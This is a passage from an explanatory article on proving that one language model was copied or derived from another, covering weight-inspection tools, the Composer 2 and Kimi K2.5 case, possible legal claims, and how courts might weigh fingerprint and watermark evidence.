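They designed it on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy. If it can't make one of the comparisons, it substitutes the average score of unrelated pairs, so that missing evidence counts neither for nor against a relationship. It reports a positive result only when the estimated probability is at least 90%, and even then describes the weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation" from the other model. When two possible parents score almost equally, it reports a tie.

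In a test on published models, the tool identified the parent of each of the 13 derivatives and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with other models. Even if those comparisons were independent, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

Weight inspection can also show how someone made a model. A model merged from two or more parents complicates a copying dispute, because permission to use one parent doesn't cover the others. Given the right candidate parents, modelDNA estimated the proportions in one published merge to within 0.011 of the documented values. MDIR identified which 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers Meta appears to have kept when it cut that model down to Llama-3.2-1B.

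Inspecting the weights doesn't help detect distillation into a separately trained model, and it requires access to the suspect model's files. For a closed service, the accuser would have to persuade the company to let a neutral expert examine the files, or ask a court to order it. Strong behavioural evidence may be most useful as grounds for such a request.

### Who copied whom?

Most similarity scores are the same in both directions, so they don't show which model was copied. Zhang states that MDIR can't tell the suspect from the victim, and relies instead on release dates, since Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B.

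Release dates are usually enough evidence when they are far apart and the earlier model was available to download. They are weaker evidence when two companies release models within weeks of each other, because the model released later may have started training first. Dated checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and training logs would help, but they come from the parties themselves.

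Release dates don't help if both models descend from a third, as two companies' fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B would. In that case, the accuser has to show that the suspect shares something the source acquired after it branched off from the common ancestor.

A few tests do indicate which model is the copy. A match in the training-order test means that the source can't be the copy, because an earlier model couldn't reflect a training order drawn later. A planted identifier also shows this if its owner published a hash of the secret before the suspect appeared.

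### Permission, and the case of Composer 2

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and sell the result, provided they pass on the licence text, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. If Huawei did start from that model, its offence would be leaving out the notices and misdescribing its own model's origin, rather than using the weights.

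The dispute over Composer 2 shows that an accuser can be right about a model's origin and still have no case. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 as its own new model. Users then spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor confirmed that it built Composer 2 on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

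A leftover name is only suggestive by itself, and so is a matching tokenizer, because a developer can adopt an open model's tokenizer without using its weights. Cursor's confirmation was much stronger evidence than either clue.

Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base, and the rest went into Cursor's own training. Composer 2 is still a derivative of Kimi K2.5, regardless of how much computing that training took.

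Some observers had reason to suspect a breach, because Kimi K2.5's public licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name prominently and Cursor's launch post didn't mention Kimi. But Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. A private agreement can replace the terms of a public licence, and nobody outside the companies could have detected such an agreement by questioning the model or examining its weights.

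Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Customers who felt misled could fairly complain about a lack of openness, but an owner whose model someone had taken would have a different grievance. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5 and that Cursor has described its training method in a paper.

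### Which legal claims could use the evidence

An owner who can establish all four points still needs a law that the use broke. The main candidates are these:

| Claim | What the owner has to show | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract or licence | The developer was bound by terms and broke them | Distillation through the developer's own accounts, or a missing credit | A developer who got the answers from someone else may never have accepted the terms |
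| Trade secret | The owner kept valuable information secret, and the developer obtained or used it improperly | Stolen closed weights | Published weights aren't secret, and any customer can see a model's answers |
| Copyright in the weights | The law protects the weights, and the developer copied them | A direct or fine-tuned copy | Whether copyright covers weights at all is unsettled |

In a contract claim against a distiller, account records are likely to matter more than any fingerprint because they can show who accepted the terms. A behavioural test could then support the claim that the distiller trained on the outputs it collected. However, a court might not enforce the terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a legal analysis from 2024, argues that many such restrictions have a weak legal basis, partly because copyright probably doesn't protect most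 weights and outputs.

Under trade secret law, whether a model was developed independently is decisive. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't count independent discovery or reverse engineering as improper means of acquiring a secret. A thief who copied files from a company's servers can't use either defence, but someone who distilled a model from a product's answers might argue that studying those answers is a kind of reverse engineering.

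In reply, owners can cite an older case, *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor had used automated queries to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so much of the underlying database could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Model answers differ from database entries, so it isn't clear that a court would extend this reasoning to distillation.

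It's unclear who, if anyone, would count as the author of a model's weights under copyright law, because an automated process produces them. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. That case concerned an image whose owner had named a machine as its only creator, and the court didn't consider model weights. A developer could argue that its engineers' choices of data and design amount to authorship, and an opponent could answer that nobody chose the individual weights. Even if copyright protected the weights, a student model trained from a random start wouldn't contain a copy of them.

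### Have courts weighed a fingerprint or a watermark?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a behavioural fingerprint or a statistical text watermark proves that one language model came from another. The Llama3-V developers apologised, Cursor confirmed its model's origin, and Huawei and its accusers argued in public statements, so none of those disputes required a judge to assess the technical evidence.

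The closest rulings concern human works. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich decided a case that GEMA, a German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the lyrics and found that the models had memorised them, ruling out coincidence because the texts were so long and complex. The court thus inferred what a model's weights contained from the model's behaviour. As with a fingerprint, that inference depends on how likely the match would be without copying. Copying is far easier to establish from a long, nearly verbatim lyric than from a modest statistical resemblance between two models.

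The same month, the High Court in London found limited trade mark infringement in pictures where the image generator Stable Diffusion had reproduced Getty Images' visible watermarks. Those watermarks were logos that anyone could recognise, so the ruling offers little guidance on a hidden pattern that only a keyholder can detect.

A US court would first decide whether to admit expert evidence about a fingerprint. Under the Supreme Court's standard in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges may ask whether others have tested and peer-reviewed the method, what its error rate is and whether experts generally accept it. The error rate would be a serious problem for most black-box tests because it changes with the source model, the prompts and the choice of unrelated models.

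An opposing expert would also ask when the examiner chose the threshold, how many other models the examiner had tried, and whether the test had ever worked on a model as large as the suspect model. The examiner can answer these questions more easily with planted identifiers or the training-order test, if the owner can prove that nobody chose the secrets or the order after seeing the suspect model.
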